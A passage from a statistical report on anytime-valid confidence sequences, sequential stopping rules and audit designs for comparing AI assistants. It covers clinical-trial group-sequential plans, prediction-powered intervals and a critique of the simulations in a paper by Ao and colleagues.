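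Bharti and colleagues therefore use a balanced test, which puts half the money on the average and half on the product. Their upper bounds on the expected time to an alarm grow as follows when there are many groups and $\alpha$ is very small:

| Test | One group deviates | All groups deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | $\log(1/\alpha) + \log k$ | $\log(1/\alpha) + \log k$ |
| Average | $\log(1/\alpha) + \log k$ | $\log(1/\alpha)$ |
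| Product | $\log(1/\alpha) + k\log k$ | $\frac1k\log(1/\alpha)$ |
| Balanced | $\log(1/\alpha) + \log k$ | $\frac1k\log(1/\alpha)$ |

The factor $1/k$ overstates the gain at ordinary error levels. If every mean deviates by $\varepsilon$, the full bound for the product also contains a term of order $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon^2)$, which does not shrink as $k$ grows. With 100 groups and $\alpha = 0.01$, this term is much larger than the term in the table. In a simulation with 250 streams, the product and balanced tests were still the fastest when three quarters of the streams deviated, but all four tests took about equally long when 30% deviated.

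Multiplying wealths also requires stronger assumptions than averaging them. The product of fair bets is fair if the groups' outcomes are independent, or if only one group produces an outcome at a time. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) develops global tests for the one-at-a-time setting. If the company monitored several assistants on the same cases, their outcomes would be dependent and the product could cause false alarms too often, but the average would remain valid.

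## How the intervals compare with fixed-sample confidence intervals

The textbook interval for an average, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is narrower than the confidence sequences described so far because it allows only one look at the data and treats the average as normally distributed, which is accurate only in large samples. A company may need protection against repeated looks, small samples, both or neither, so it helps to know how much each protection widens the interval.

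### One look and many looks

A fixed-sample interval keeps $\mathbb{P}(\text{miss at } N) \le \alpha$ for each $N$ separately, while a confidence sequence keeps $\mathbb{P}(\text{miss at some } N) \le \alpha$. The difference matters if a company compares two equally good assistants by testing at the 5% level after every batch of audits and stopping as soon as one looks better. The company will declare a false winner if any of the tests errs, and only the confidence sequence's guarantee limits the chance of that.

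In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast this chance grows for binomial, normal and exponential data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for normal data and equally spaced looks. The last column comes from *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* and applies to yes-or-no results tested after every pair.

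| Looks at a 5% test | Chance of a false winner, normal data | Chance of a false winner, yes-or-no data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |

With unlimited looks, the chance of a false winner is 100%, by the law of the iterated logarithm. This chance grows slowly because successive looks share most of their data. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false winner 40% of the time.

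The yes-or-no figures are lower because a short run of such results can rarely reach significance. Among pairs in which exactly one assistant succeeds, a false winner can first appear after six pairs, if one assistant has won all six, which has probability $2/64 = 3.1\%$. The only other way to get a false winner within ten pairs is for one assistant to win eight of the first nine, with its single loss among the first six. That adds $12/512 = 2.3\%$, for a total of 5.5%. By 100 pairs, this effect has mostly disappeared.

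### What 1,000 scores give

The table compares half-widths for scores between 0 and 1, with $N = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs when a score is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last column shows how many scores each method needs to match the textbook interval's precision.

| Interval | Where it holds | Half-width | Scores needed for 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
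| Normal approximation | One planned $N$, if large | 0.031 | 1,000 |
| Hoeffding | One planned $N$ | 0.043 | 1,920 |
| Normal mixture, tuned to the sample size | Every $N$ | 0.048 | 2,400 |
| Smooth stitching, two-sided | Every $N$ from 4 | 0.064 | 4,430 |
| Doubling blocks | Every $N$ | 0.066 | 6,250 |

The first two half-widths are $1.96 \times 0.5/\sqrt N$ and $\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/(2N)}$. Ramdas gives the smooth curve for scores between −1 and 1. Halving his interval to fit scores between 0 and 1 gives a half-width of about 0.066 instead of 0.064, but his formula is defined from the first score onward.

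The mixture's half-width is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(V+r)\,\log\frac{V+r}{r\,\alpha^2}},$$

with $V = N/4$. The tuning parameter $r$, called $\rho$ in the derivation, decides where the sequence is tightest. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

$$\frac{V}{r} - \log\left(1 + \frac{V}{r}\right) = 2\log\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

which is where the earlier value of $V/8.2$ for $\alpha = 0.05$ comes from.

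| Sequence tuned to | Half-width at $N=100$ | At $N=1{,}000$ | At $N=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 100$ | 0.152 | 0.051 | 0.018 |
| $N = 1{,}000$ | 0.191 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| $N = 10{,}000$ | 0.447 | 0.060 | 0.015 |

A company unsure how long its comparison will run is better off guessing low when it tunes the interval. At 1,000 scores, an interval tuned for 100 scores is 7% wider than one tuned for 1,000, while an interval tuned for 10,000 is 26% wider.

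### Two prices that overlap

Most of the difference between the textbook interval's half-width of 0.031 and the anytime-valid interval's 0.048 comes from dropping the normal approximation, not from allowing repeated looks. Hoeffding's interval, which drops the approximation but still allows a single look, has a half-width of 0.043, 39% wider than the textbook interval. Allowing every look adds another 12%.

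The split is different in the other order. A mixture interval that relies on the normal approximation has a half-width of 0.048, 55% more than the textbook interval's. Dropping the approximation then does not widen the interval, because the variance bound of 1/4 is exact for these scores.

The two sources of extra width overlap because Hoeffding's interval is loose at any single sample size. It extends 2.7 standard errors on either side, and a normally distributed average falls that far from its mean only 0.7% of the time. The rest of the permitted 5% is available for other looks. Hoeffding's interval for a planned 1,000 scores needs no widening even if the company looks after every score up to the thousandth. The single-bet proof shows that the running error stays below 42.9 throughout, so the half-width is $42.9/n$ at each earlier $n$ and 0.043 at the end.

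When the variance is smaller, most of the extra width comes from assuming the worst-case variance. For an assistant that succeeds 95% of the time, the normal half-width at 1,000 scores is 0.014, while Hoeffding's remains 0.043. The empirical-Bernstein interval in Ramdas's tutorial, a standard fixed-sample interval that uses the observed variance, gives 0.031. A confidence sequence built from observed squares, with its weight set for 1,000 scores, gives about 0.021, which is narrower than the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein intervals even though the sequence holds at every $N$.

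Selective audits make the normal approximation less reliable. Suppose a judge gives a score of 1 to every answer from an assistant that succeeds 95% of the time, and the company audits 10% of answers at random. Each corrected score is 1, or −9 if an audit finds a failure. There is a 37% chance that audits find no failures in the first 200 evaluations. The sample variance is then zero, and the "95%" interval is the single point 1. Even after 1,000 evaluations and about 100 audits, the interval misses the true value about 13% of the time. These errors occur even if the company fixes the sample size in advance and doesn't look at the results early.

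### A few scheduled looks

Clinical researchers faced the same choice decades ago. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had analysed interim results. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no rule. He recommended a group-sequential plan, which fixes a small number of looks in advance and tests each at a significance level stricter than 5%. Five looks require a level of 1.58% each, and ten require 1.06%. The James Lind Library article *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with nearly the same threshold for ten looks, 1.07%, four years before Pocock.

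In one lymphoma trial, tumours responded in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on another. This difference would be significant at the 5% level in a single test. It isn't significant under a plan with five looks at the data, which requires significance at the 1.58% level, and Pocock calls it interesting but inconclusive.

For scores between 0 and 1, Pocock's five-look plan gives a half-width of 0.038 at the last look, $N = 1{,}000$. The O'Brien–Fleming plan uses a flat boundary for the running error, which makes early stopping hard and leaves most of the permitted error for the end. With five looks, its half-width is 0.161 at $N = 200$ and 0.032 at $N = 1{,}000$, slightly wider than the textbook interval's 0.031.

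Scheduled looks also save data on average. If two assistants are 0.05 apart, the variance is as large as possible, and every answer is audited, a single test with a 90% chance of detecting the gap needs about 4,200 answers in total. By Pocock's figures, five looks raise the maximum to about 5,070 but cut the average to 2,880. Pocock concluded that continual testing had no statistical advantage over five equally spaced looks. In another of his examples, testing after every pair of patients required 116.6 patients on average and 242 at most, compared with 115.2 and 203 for five looks.

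That conclusion depends on how much harm delay causes. Lindon, of Netflix, argued in 2026 for continuous monitoring of software releases, because a faulty release harms users for as long as it stays live. He added that AI agents that run experiments, inspect the results and launch follow-ups recreate the problem of repeated looks. Group-sequential plans also require discipline, because a manager who asks for an unscheduled sixth look is no longer following the plan.

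*Confidence Horizons* gives intervals that allow a look at every evaluation between a first sample size $m$ and a last one $\Delta m$, without a fixed schedule. If the intervals shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, the multiplier that replaces 1.96 depends only on the ratio $\Delta$. It is about 2.5 for $\Delta = 2$, 2.8 for $\Delta = 10$ and 3.1 for $\Delta = 100$. At 1,000 scores, the half-widths are 0.040, 0.045 and 0.049. Setting a last sample size therefore gives narrower intervals than a well-tuned mixture only if $\Delta$ is fairly small, and the advantage is gone by $\Delta = 100$.

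A flat boundary gives a narrower interval at the deadline, with a half-width of 0.035 at $N = 1{,}000$ even if the company watches from the start. An experiment in the same paper compared six arms over a window from 500 to 1,500 observations. A confidence horizon separated the best two at about 800, while a sequence with no deadline did not separate them within the window. The paper also finds that continuous looks reach a decision sooner on average, but a few scheduled looks are slightly more likely to detect a difference by the deadline.

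A more cautious design stops early only when the planned test is almost certain to reject the null hypothesis (here, that the assistants are equal). *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) tracks the probability of that rejection, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true. Under that assumption, the probability is a martingale that starts at the test's error level. By Ville's inequality, a company that plans a test at 4.5% and stops when the probability reaches 0.9 has an error probability of at most $0.045/0.9 = 5\%$. The design loses little power at the planned end, but it rarely stops early. Stopping halfway through would require a difference of about 4.1 standard errors, compared with 3.2 for the flat boundary.

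### Asymptotic confidence sequences

An asymptotic confidence sequence keeps the unlimited looks and accepts the normal approximation. If the company first looks at sample size $m$, the guarantee is

$$\liminf_{m\to\infty}\ \mathbb{P}\left(\theta \in C_N \text{ for all } N \ge m\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The version Ramdas presents is the mixture formula with $V = \hat\sigma^2 N$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance. It requires independent draws with a finite variance, but the range of the scores need not be known. For the assistant that succeeds 95% of the time, it gives a half-width of 0.021 at 1,000 scores, about the same as the exact sequence based on observed squares. The approximation therefore gains little when a company has bounded scores and uniform data.

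The weak point is the choice of $m$, because the theorem doesn't specify how large it must be. *Exploration in the Limit* (2026) uses such sequences to find the best of several arms, and its error guarantee covers only looks after an initial burn-in period. In the *Confidence Horizons* simulations, the approximation became good at about $m = 100$ for a skewed distribution. The corrected scores in the example above are far more skewed, and 1,000 of them were not enough for even a single look.

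### What AI evaluators are advised to do

Standard advice on AI evaluation is for fixed samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that reports usually highlighted the highest score without testing whether the lead was statistically significant. He recommended computing standard errors from the central limit theorem, analyzing the differences between two models question by question, and calculating beforehand whether the benchmark has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

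Miller also warned about questions that come in groups. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. In his data, the standard error was 1.34 points when it accounted for this grouping and 0.44 when it assumed independent questions. A confidence sequence will also be too narrow if a company counts each question as an independent draw. Treating each passage as one evaluation, with its average score, restores the condition that the proofs need.

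Newer guidance from the US standards institute NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two quantities that an interval can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An audited mean is a generalized accuracy. The guidance shows estimates of generalized accuracy both from simple averages and from a statistical model of the questions.

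### Prediction-powered intervals

Prediction-powered inference is the fixed-sample relative of the corrected score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled dataset with predictions from any machine-learning system, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. For a mean, with $n$ labelled cases and $M$ others, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} \tilde F_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i).$$

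The prediction-powered estimate is the average prediction $F$ on the $M$ unlabelled cases plus the average residual $Y-F$ on the $n$ labelled ones. Under the normal approximation, its 95% confidence interval has half-width $1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(F)/M + \mathrm{Var}(Y-F)/n}$.

Using the judge's scores can narrow an interval by more than allowing repeated looks widens it. Suppose one assistant succeeds in half of 10,000 evaluations, with 10% uniform auditing and a mean squared residual of 0.05. The normal interval from the 1,000 audited outcomes alone has a half-width of 0.031. Averaging the corrected scores instead gives a half-width of 0.016 for a single look. The observed-squares confidence sequence, tuned to this sample size, has a half-width of 0.025 and is valid at every look.

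The prediction-powered guarantee holds only if the number of labels is chosen in advance. *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) extends it to repeated looks by applying the asymptotic mixture formula to the same estimate. The method also multiplies the prediction by a fitted coefficient, so that poor predictions count for less. With plentiful unlabelled data and a correlation $c$ between prediction and outcome, the interval's width is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. In the paper's three simulated settings, that factor is 0.10 for accurate predictions, 0.62 for noisier ones and 0.95 for very noisy ones.

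A company that trusts its judge can narrow the interval further by stating in advance that the average residual is probably near zero. Kilian and colleagues prove that the sequence keeps its asymptotic guarantee even if this belief is wrong. But the sequence then becomes wider, and in their simulations it widened most with a normal prior as the judge's bias grew. On real records of flights, forests and galaxies, the sequences that used predictions were narrower than those that used labels alone. From the 40th label onward, the chance that a sequence ever excluded the true value stayed below the permitted 10%.

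These experiments start with a large pool of predictions and add labels one by one. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) is closer to selective auditing. Its guarantee is exact and allows the prediction model to change during the run, but every case must have a positive chance of being labeled. Gao and colleagues go further by combining several judges and adapting the audit probabilities under a long-run budget.

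### When each is the better tool

For a finite benchmark that the company scores in full and reads once, a fixed-sample interval is the better choice. If all 385 banking queries in the replay had labels and the company cared only about those queries, it would know each accuracy exactly and need no interval. For the wider population of queries, the normal half-width is at most 0.050, while a tuned mixture gives 0.077. The extra width has no benefit here, because the company will neither stop early nor run more queries. This holds only if the company really does read the results just once. If it would order another thousand queries whenever the result was unclear, it is already using a stopping rule.

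Early stopping is useful when the gap between two assistants may be much larger than the company planned for. The next table again assumes that the company audits every answer and that the variance is as large as possible. Each assistant answers a separate set of cases. The fixed plan has a 90% chance of finding the better assistant. The confidence sequence for the difference uses the normal mixture, tuned for a gap of 0.05. All figures are numbers of answers per assistant.

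| True gap | Fixed plan that knows the gap | Sequence: at least half of runs decided by | Sequence: at least 90% decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 130 | 180 | 290 |
| 0.10 | 530 | 520 | 950 |
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 1,840 | 3,780 |
| 0.02 | 13,100 | 12,800 | 26,100 |

The fixed plan needs roughly half as much data as the sequence for a 90% chance of a decision, but only if the company already knows the gap, which the evaluation is meant to estimate. A plan made for a gap of 0.05 uses 2,100 answers per assistant even when the gap is 0.20, as it is between Assistants 1 and 4, where the sequence would usually finish after a few hundred. If the gap is only 0.02, the same fixed plan finds the better assistant about a quarter of the time, and when it doesn't, the company has no valid way to continue it. The sequence can continue, although collecting enough data may be too expensive.

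### A fixed sample size when verdicts are late

Late audits make it unclear what a "fixed" sample size refers to. Suppose the company plans to analyse the first 1,000 verdicts that come back. It submits 100 answers per unit of time from an assistant that succeeds 70% of the time, and reviewers take 1 unit for a success and 5 for a failure. The thousandth verdict arrives at about time 12.2, when 784 successes and 216 failures have come back. The estimate is therefore 0.78, with a half-width below 0.03. This interval almost certainly misses 0.70, even though the company fixed the sample size and looked only once.

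The company must define its sample as the first 1,000 answers submitted and wait for every verdict, which in this example takes until about time 15. The same applies to group-sequential plans, where each scheduled analysis must wait for its last outstanding audit. Pocock suggested allowing every patient a fixed period, say three months, to respond. In the lymphoma trial, this would have moved the first analysis from January to April 1973, while new patients kept entering.

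Results from those extra patients arrive after the decision to stop and can weaken the evidence for it. Pocock wrote in 1978 that nobody had satisfactorily solved this problem for survival data, and he suggested an ordinary fixed-sample analysis with an informal note that a stopping rule had been used. A confidence sequence remains valid with the late verdicts included, as long as the company adds them in order of submission.

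## Simulation studies of coverage, cost and delay

Simulations are a good way to measure how conservative the intervals are and how much late verdicts slow a comparison. They can't show that a company meets the conditions of the proofs, because a simulation is programmed to draw fresh cases and audit them with exactly the recorded probabilities, and a real review team may do neither.

Both 2026 versions of the paper by Ao and colleagues include simulations. The runs in the March version need checking because they stopped much earlier than the intervals printed there would allow.

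### How often an interval misses

For the March version, Ao and colleagues generated 1,000 streams of equally likely zeros and ones. They updated the interval after every observation and counted a stream as a miss if any of its intervals excluded the true mean of 0.5.

| Permitted error | Streams with a miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% |

Coverage was therefore 98.8% at a 95% target and 90.2% at an 80% target. Some of this excess coverage is unavoidable, because part of the boundary's error allowance is for observations after the stream ends. The test also used the hardest kind of score, for which the clock $V = N/4$ is exact. The judge's scores for the four assistants have a standard deviation only a fifth as large, so their intervals would almost never miss the true value.

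The streams involved no audits, no choice between candidates and no stopping decision. They tested the interval for the cheap score, but not the much wider one for the residual.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that error bounds were similarly conservative for single-look audits. It estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 80.54%, from a limited number of human labels, with answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points. If the errors are roughly normal, about 4% of such estimates are off by more than five points, while Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that at most 74% are. The observed error frequencies stayed below the Hoeffding bounds.

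### Targeted audits and a cost that halves

The March cost experiment has four candidates with audited means of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The judge's score is the outcome plus 0.1 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, cut off at 0 and 1. Each score costs 1 unit, each audit costs 20, and a run can last up to 20,000 evaluations. Over 20 runs per audit rule, Ao and colleagues found an average cost of 1,552 units for uniform auditing, typically at a 10% rate, and 809 units for auditing in proportion to the estimated square root of $g$, the expected squared residual. The saving was 48% to 50% at gaps of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20.

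This judge's score is unusually close to the outcome. Its mean squared residual is between 0.011 and 0.019, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the four assistants in the running example.

In a related experiment, auditing everything cost 10,500 units, and a rule that never audited chose the best candidate in 0% of runs. The judge just described can't have produced the second result, because with a shared bias of 0.1 its mean scores are about 0.72, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.46, which is the correct order. The biases must have differed between candidates, but Ao and colleagues do not give their sizes.

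### The reported costs do not fit the printed intervals

At a 10% audit rate, an evaluation costs $1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3$ units on average, so 1,552 units pay for about 520 evaluations. Suppose, generously, that the two leading candidates received 250 each and the other two almost none. The March formula then gives a half-width for the cheap score alone of

$$\frac{1.7}{250}\sqrt{62.5\left(\log\log 125 + 0.72\log\frac{5.2}{0.00625}\right)} \approx 0.14.$$

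The rule stops only when the gap between the two estimates exceeds the sum of the two candidates' half-widths. Even without the residual, that sum is 0.27, while the true gap is 0.10. The residual adds much more, because the audit floor can't be above 0.1 when the company audits at 10%, and a floor of 0.1 gives a residual half-width of 2.9. With these intervals, the two leaders would need about a million evaluations each for the rule to stop.

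The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed audit rate. If the targeted runs had included no audits, 809 units would have covered 809 evaluations, or about 400 for each leader, and the cheap-score half-widths would still add up to more than 0.2.

The saving is also hard to explain. Better targeting can't narrow the reported half-width, because the worst-case clock doesn't depend on which answers the company audits. Targeting could have lowered the cost through fewer audits, but a cost of 809 units for 520 evaluations would mean an audit rate below 3%.

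Another experiment in the March version used the noisy and quiet segments from the earlier example, with a fixed average audit rate. The best split between them reduces $\mathbb{E}[g/\pi]$ by 13%. The simulated saving was 21.2% with known variances and 7.8% with learned ones. The 21.2% saving is larger than the gain in precision can explain, though chance may account for some of the excess.

A further check uses no formula from the paper. Even if every evaluation were audited, a rule that errs at most 5% of the time would have to distinguish the true world, where the leaders succeed at rates of 0.7 and 0.6, from one where both rates are close to 0.65 and the second candidate is slightly better. Each evaluation adds about 0.0055 to the expected log-likelihood ratio between these worlds. The rule needs a total of at least $0.9\log 19 \approx 2.65$ on average, which takes about 480 evaluations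 of the two leaders alone. If the targeted runs also audited 10% of answers, they used only about 270 evaluations in total, which is too few for any rule with a guaranteed error of 5%.

The simulations must therefore have used narrower intervals or another stopping rule. The paper's appendices on the additional experiments and the real-model trials describe the audit rules, prompts, delays and time limits, but don't specify the intervals or the stopping rule. Ao and colleagues say that intervals which adapt to the observed variance could reduce costs in practice. But the observed-squares sequence described earlier would still be too wide, because with four candidates and a floor of 0.1, its half-width at 250 evaluations is at least 0.19.

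In the March cost runs, targeted auditing was cheaper than uniform auditing under a faster rule. The runs did not measure the cost of the procedure with the proven error guarantee. Twenty runs are also too few to establish that the faster rule is safe, because a rule with a 14% error rate has a 5% chance of making no errors in 20 runs.

### Sixty trials with late verdicts

The March delay trials used real models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-5-nano answered 14 maths problems, and gpt-4.1-mini judged the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right every time, while gpt-5-nano, which was limited to 50 output tokens, was right about 7% of the time, a gap of 0.93. The permitted error was 10%, and each run had a limit of 300 evaluations.

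Ao and colleagues ran 20 trials for each of three audit rules, and all 60 chose the better model. Fixed auditing at 10% took 183 evaluations on average and fixed auditing at 30% took 93. A targeted rule took 97 and audited about 40% of answers. They also measured coverage and the extra evaluations caused by delay, with 20 trials for each kind of delay:

| Delay, counted in evaluations | Coverage | Median extra evaluations | 95th percentile |
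|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded: 0 to 10, equally likely | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| Geometric, mean about 2.3 | 95% | 1 | 4 |
| Heavy-tailed, cut off at 50 | 95% | 3 | 12 |

These delays are a weak test of the method. With 10% auditing and an average delay of five evaluations, only 0.5 audits are pending on average. The delays were also unrelated to the outcomes, so audits of failures took no longer on average than audits of successes. The 95% coverage represents 19 of 20 trials, which is plausible even if the true coverage is as low as 78%.

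The judge was also unrealistic, because its prompt included the correct answer. In the November version, Ao and colleagues say that such a score is not the cheap score in their model, which must be available before an audit. That version uses the maths problems as an example of scoring rules.

The stopping times again conflict with the printed intervals, even though the gap between the models is very large. After 183 evaluations, or about 92 per model, the March formula gives a half-width of about 0.2 for the cheap score and 4.4 for the residual at a floor of 0.1. The two half-widths would have to add up to less than about 0.93 to separate the models, but their sum is still about 3.6 at the limit of 300 evaluations, so no run with 10% auditing could have stopped.

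Under two kinds of delay, one trial in 20 missed a true mean. The intervals that the paper proves valid would practically never miss a mean between 0 and 1, because they extend more than three units either side of the estimate. The coverage figures therefore also suggest that the trials used narrower intervals. The trials show that a large gap remains easy to detect when verdicts are slightly late, but they don't test the delay correction with the intervals proved valid.

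### The printed intervals in a direct test

The November version includes such a test, though without delays. Ao and colleagues ran the leader-and-challenger rule 1,000 times on the four assistants from the running example, with a floor of 0.05 and audit probabilities of 10% and 40% for the two kinds of case. This time they used the doubling-block intervals exactly as printed.

| Evaluations in total | Mean interval length | Average loss from choosing the leader | Runs stopped |
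|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.3 | 0.069 | 0 |
| 500 | 22.3 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 11.1 | 0.013 | 0 |

Every interval in every run contained its true mean, but an interval 11 units long would normally contain every possible mean. The estimates were already useful after 2,000 evaluations, when the assistant with the highest estimate was on average only 0.013 worse than the best (third column), although the intervals still ruled out nothing. By the printed formula, Assistants 1 and 2 would each need about 20 million evaluations before their intervals typically stopped overlapping.

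### When reviewers cannot keep up

The November review queue is the most informative simulation of delay. It applies the observed-squares betting sequence to completed prefixes, so its intervals are narrow enough to settle a comparison.

Ao and colleagues submitted answers from the four assistants in a fixed rotation, at 0.6 or 1.1 answers per unit of time. Every answer in a run had the same chance of being audited, either 40%, 70% or 100%. One or two reviewers worked through a single queue in order of arrival. A success took one unit of time to review and a failure took five. A run stopped when an assistant could be certified as within 0.05 of the best, or after 20,000 submissions. Each score had a cost of 1 and each audit a cost of 10.

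The assistants fail 40% of the time on average, so the mean review time is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2.6$ units. With submission rate $r$, audit share $p$ and $m$ reviewers, each reviewer's load is $2.6\,rp/m$. The queue keeps growing when the load is above 1.

| Submission rate | Reviewers | Audited | Load per reviewer | Certified, of 200 | Mean cost | Audits pending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
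| 0.6 | 1 | 40% | 0.62 | 183 | 72,543 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 70% | 1.09 | 199 | 111,862 | 832 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 1.56 | 133 | 201,976 | 6,593 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 40% | 0.31 | 183 | 72,536 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 70% | 0.55 | 200 | 102,363 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 100% | 0.78 | 200 | 133,946 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 40% | 1.14 | 165 | 81,265 | 821 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 70% | 2.00 | 16 | 159,295 | 6,976 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 100% | 2.86 | 0 | 220,000 | 13,005 |
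| 1.1 | 2 | 40% | 0.57 | 183 | 72,557 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 70% | 1.00 | 200 | 103,281 | 77 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 100% | 1.43 | 169 | 189,258 | 5,177 |

With one reviewer and the faster submission rate, auditing every answer certified none of the 200 runs, while auditing 40% certified 165. The lower audit rate did better because the reviewer's verdicts covered more of the submissions. At 1.1 answers per unit of time, 20,000 submissions take about 18,200 units, and one reviewer can return about 7,000 verdicts in that time whatever share the company audits. Those verdicts cover only the first 7,000 answers if the company audits everything, but the first 17,500 if it audits 40%, because unaudited answers need no review.

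The next table shows the consequences at the end of such a run. The "lead needed" is twice the half-width minus the tolerance of 0.05. Assistant 1's true lead over Assistant 2 is 0.05.

| Audited | Usable answers per assistant | Half-width | Lead needed | Runs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,370 | 0.044 | 0.04 | 165 |
| 70% | 2,500 | 0.061 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 100% | 1,750 | 0.080 | 0.11 | 0 |

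Each estimated lead has a standard error of about 0.016, so it is likely to reach 0.04 and occasionally reaches 0.07, but 0.11 is nearly four standard errors above the true value. Fully audited answers are each more informative than answers with a 40% chance of an audit, but there are fewer than half as many of them, so they provide less information in total.

Adding a second reviewer raised the number of runs certified under full auditing from 0 to 169. Auditing more helped when capacity was ample. At the slower rate with two reviewers, 70% and full auditing each certified all 200 runs, while 40% auditing certified 183. But full auditing cost 85% more than 40% auditing. In the worst condition, the reviewer needed another 33,800 units of time to clear the queue after the run ended, almost twice the length of the run.

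Of the 2,400 runs, 1,831 stopped, and all of those chose an acceptable assistant. Assistants 1 and 2 both count as acceptable because they are 0.05 apart. The 12 conditions shared the same 200 sets of random draws, so the runs provide less evidence than 2,400 independent runs would. With 40% auditing, all intervals contained the true values in 199 of 200 runs. With the other two audit rates, they did so in every run.

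This queue suits completed prefixes because reviewers start audits in order and lose none, so a single old audit never blocks thousands of later scores. The audit shares are also far above the company's 10%, which makes the corrected scores much less noisy. The experiment uses a fixed rotation instead of the leader-and-challenger rule, so it doesn't show how delay would affect which assistant runs next.

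### Shared labels and a different stopping rule

Another November experiment measures how much the company saves when one label scores several candidates. Ao and colleagues compared three candidates with audited means of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.54. They gave the stopping rule three fully specified worlds, one of which generated the data. Each world has a different winner, because Candidate 2's mean is 0.64 in the second world and Candidate 3's mean is 0.62 in the third.

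After each case, the rule calculates the log-likelihood of the data under each world. It keeps the worlds within $\log(2/0.05) \approx 3.7$ of the highest log-likelihood, and stops when they all have the same winner. The rule does not use a confidence sequence for an audited mean. Evaluating each candidate costs 1 unit, and each label costs 10. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Rule | Cost, independent outcomes | Wrong choices | Cost, correlated outcomes | Wrong choices |
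|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses candidates and audits jointly | 4,585 | 47 | 2,287 | 45 |
| One candidate per case | 5,145 | 44 | 5,176 | 49 |
| Audit rate set before seeing the case | 5,312 | 30 | 2,517 | 38 |
| All three candidates on every case | 4,316 | 48 | 2,245 | 39 |

The joint rule cost 11% less than running one candidate per case when the candidates' outcomes were independent, and 56% less when they tended to succeed and fail on the same cases. It has the lowest possible cost in the limit of very small error probabilities, but at 5% the simpler rule of running all three candidates on every case cost slightly less.

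With independent outcomes, the joint rule needed about 370 labels to resolve a gap of 0.03, far fewer than any interval in this report would need. It needs fewer because the three possible worlds are known in advance. The joint rule chose wrongly in 47 of 1,000 runs, close to the 50 that a 5% error rate allows.

The joint rule relies on that knowledge being correct. In the second world with correlated outcomes, Ao and colleagues shifted the success rates by 0.025 in opposite directions for the two kinds of case, without changing any candidate's mean. The joint rule then chose the wrong candidate in 433 of 1,000 runs.

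They also tested a rule that needs no list of worlds, audits every case and bets on the difference between two candidates' outcomes, much like the betting games described earlier. Across 90 variations of the original worlds, with 1,000 runs each, it made one wrong choice in 90,000 runs, where a 5% error rate would allow 4,500. Its mean cost was 221,201 units. Using separate confidence sequences for the candidates cost about five times as much, at 1,152,425 units, and left 627 runs undecided after 1.5 million cases. Both methods still assume fresh cases and outcomes that do not depend on which other candidates run alongside, and the simulation satisfied both conditions by design.

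## Studies on real evaluation records, and where the assumptions fail

Both 2026 versions of the paper by Ao and colleagues use real model outputs and human labels, which contain errors that nobody programmed into a simulation. Three independent studies apply related methods to other data.

### Three case studies from the March version

| Study | Candidates | Limit on evaluations | Runs that chose the best | How the runs ended |
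|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 3 | 200 | 40 of 40 | No stopping data, probably at the limit |
| Service design | 6 | 500 | 75% to 85% | All at the limit |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 200 | 32% | All at the limit |

In the support-ticket study, each candidate sorted customer tickets into five priority levels. The outcome was accuracy, with partial credit for near misses, minus half a point per 300 output tokens. A small model with a short prompt scored 0.852, ahead of two wordier configurations at 0.682 and 0.284. With 10% auditing, all 40 runs chose the small model.

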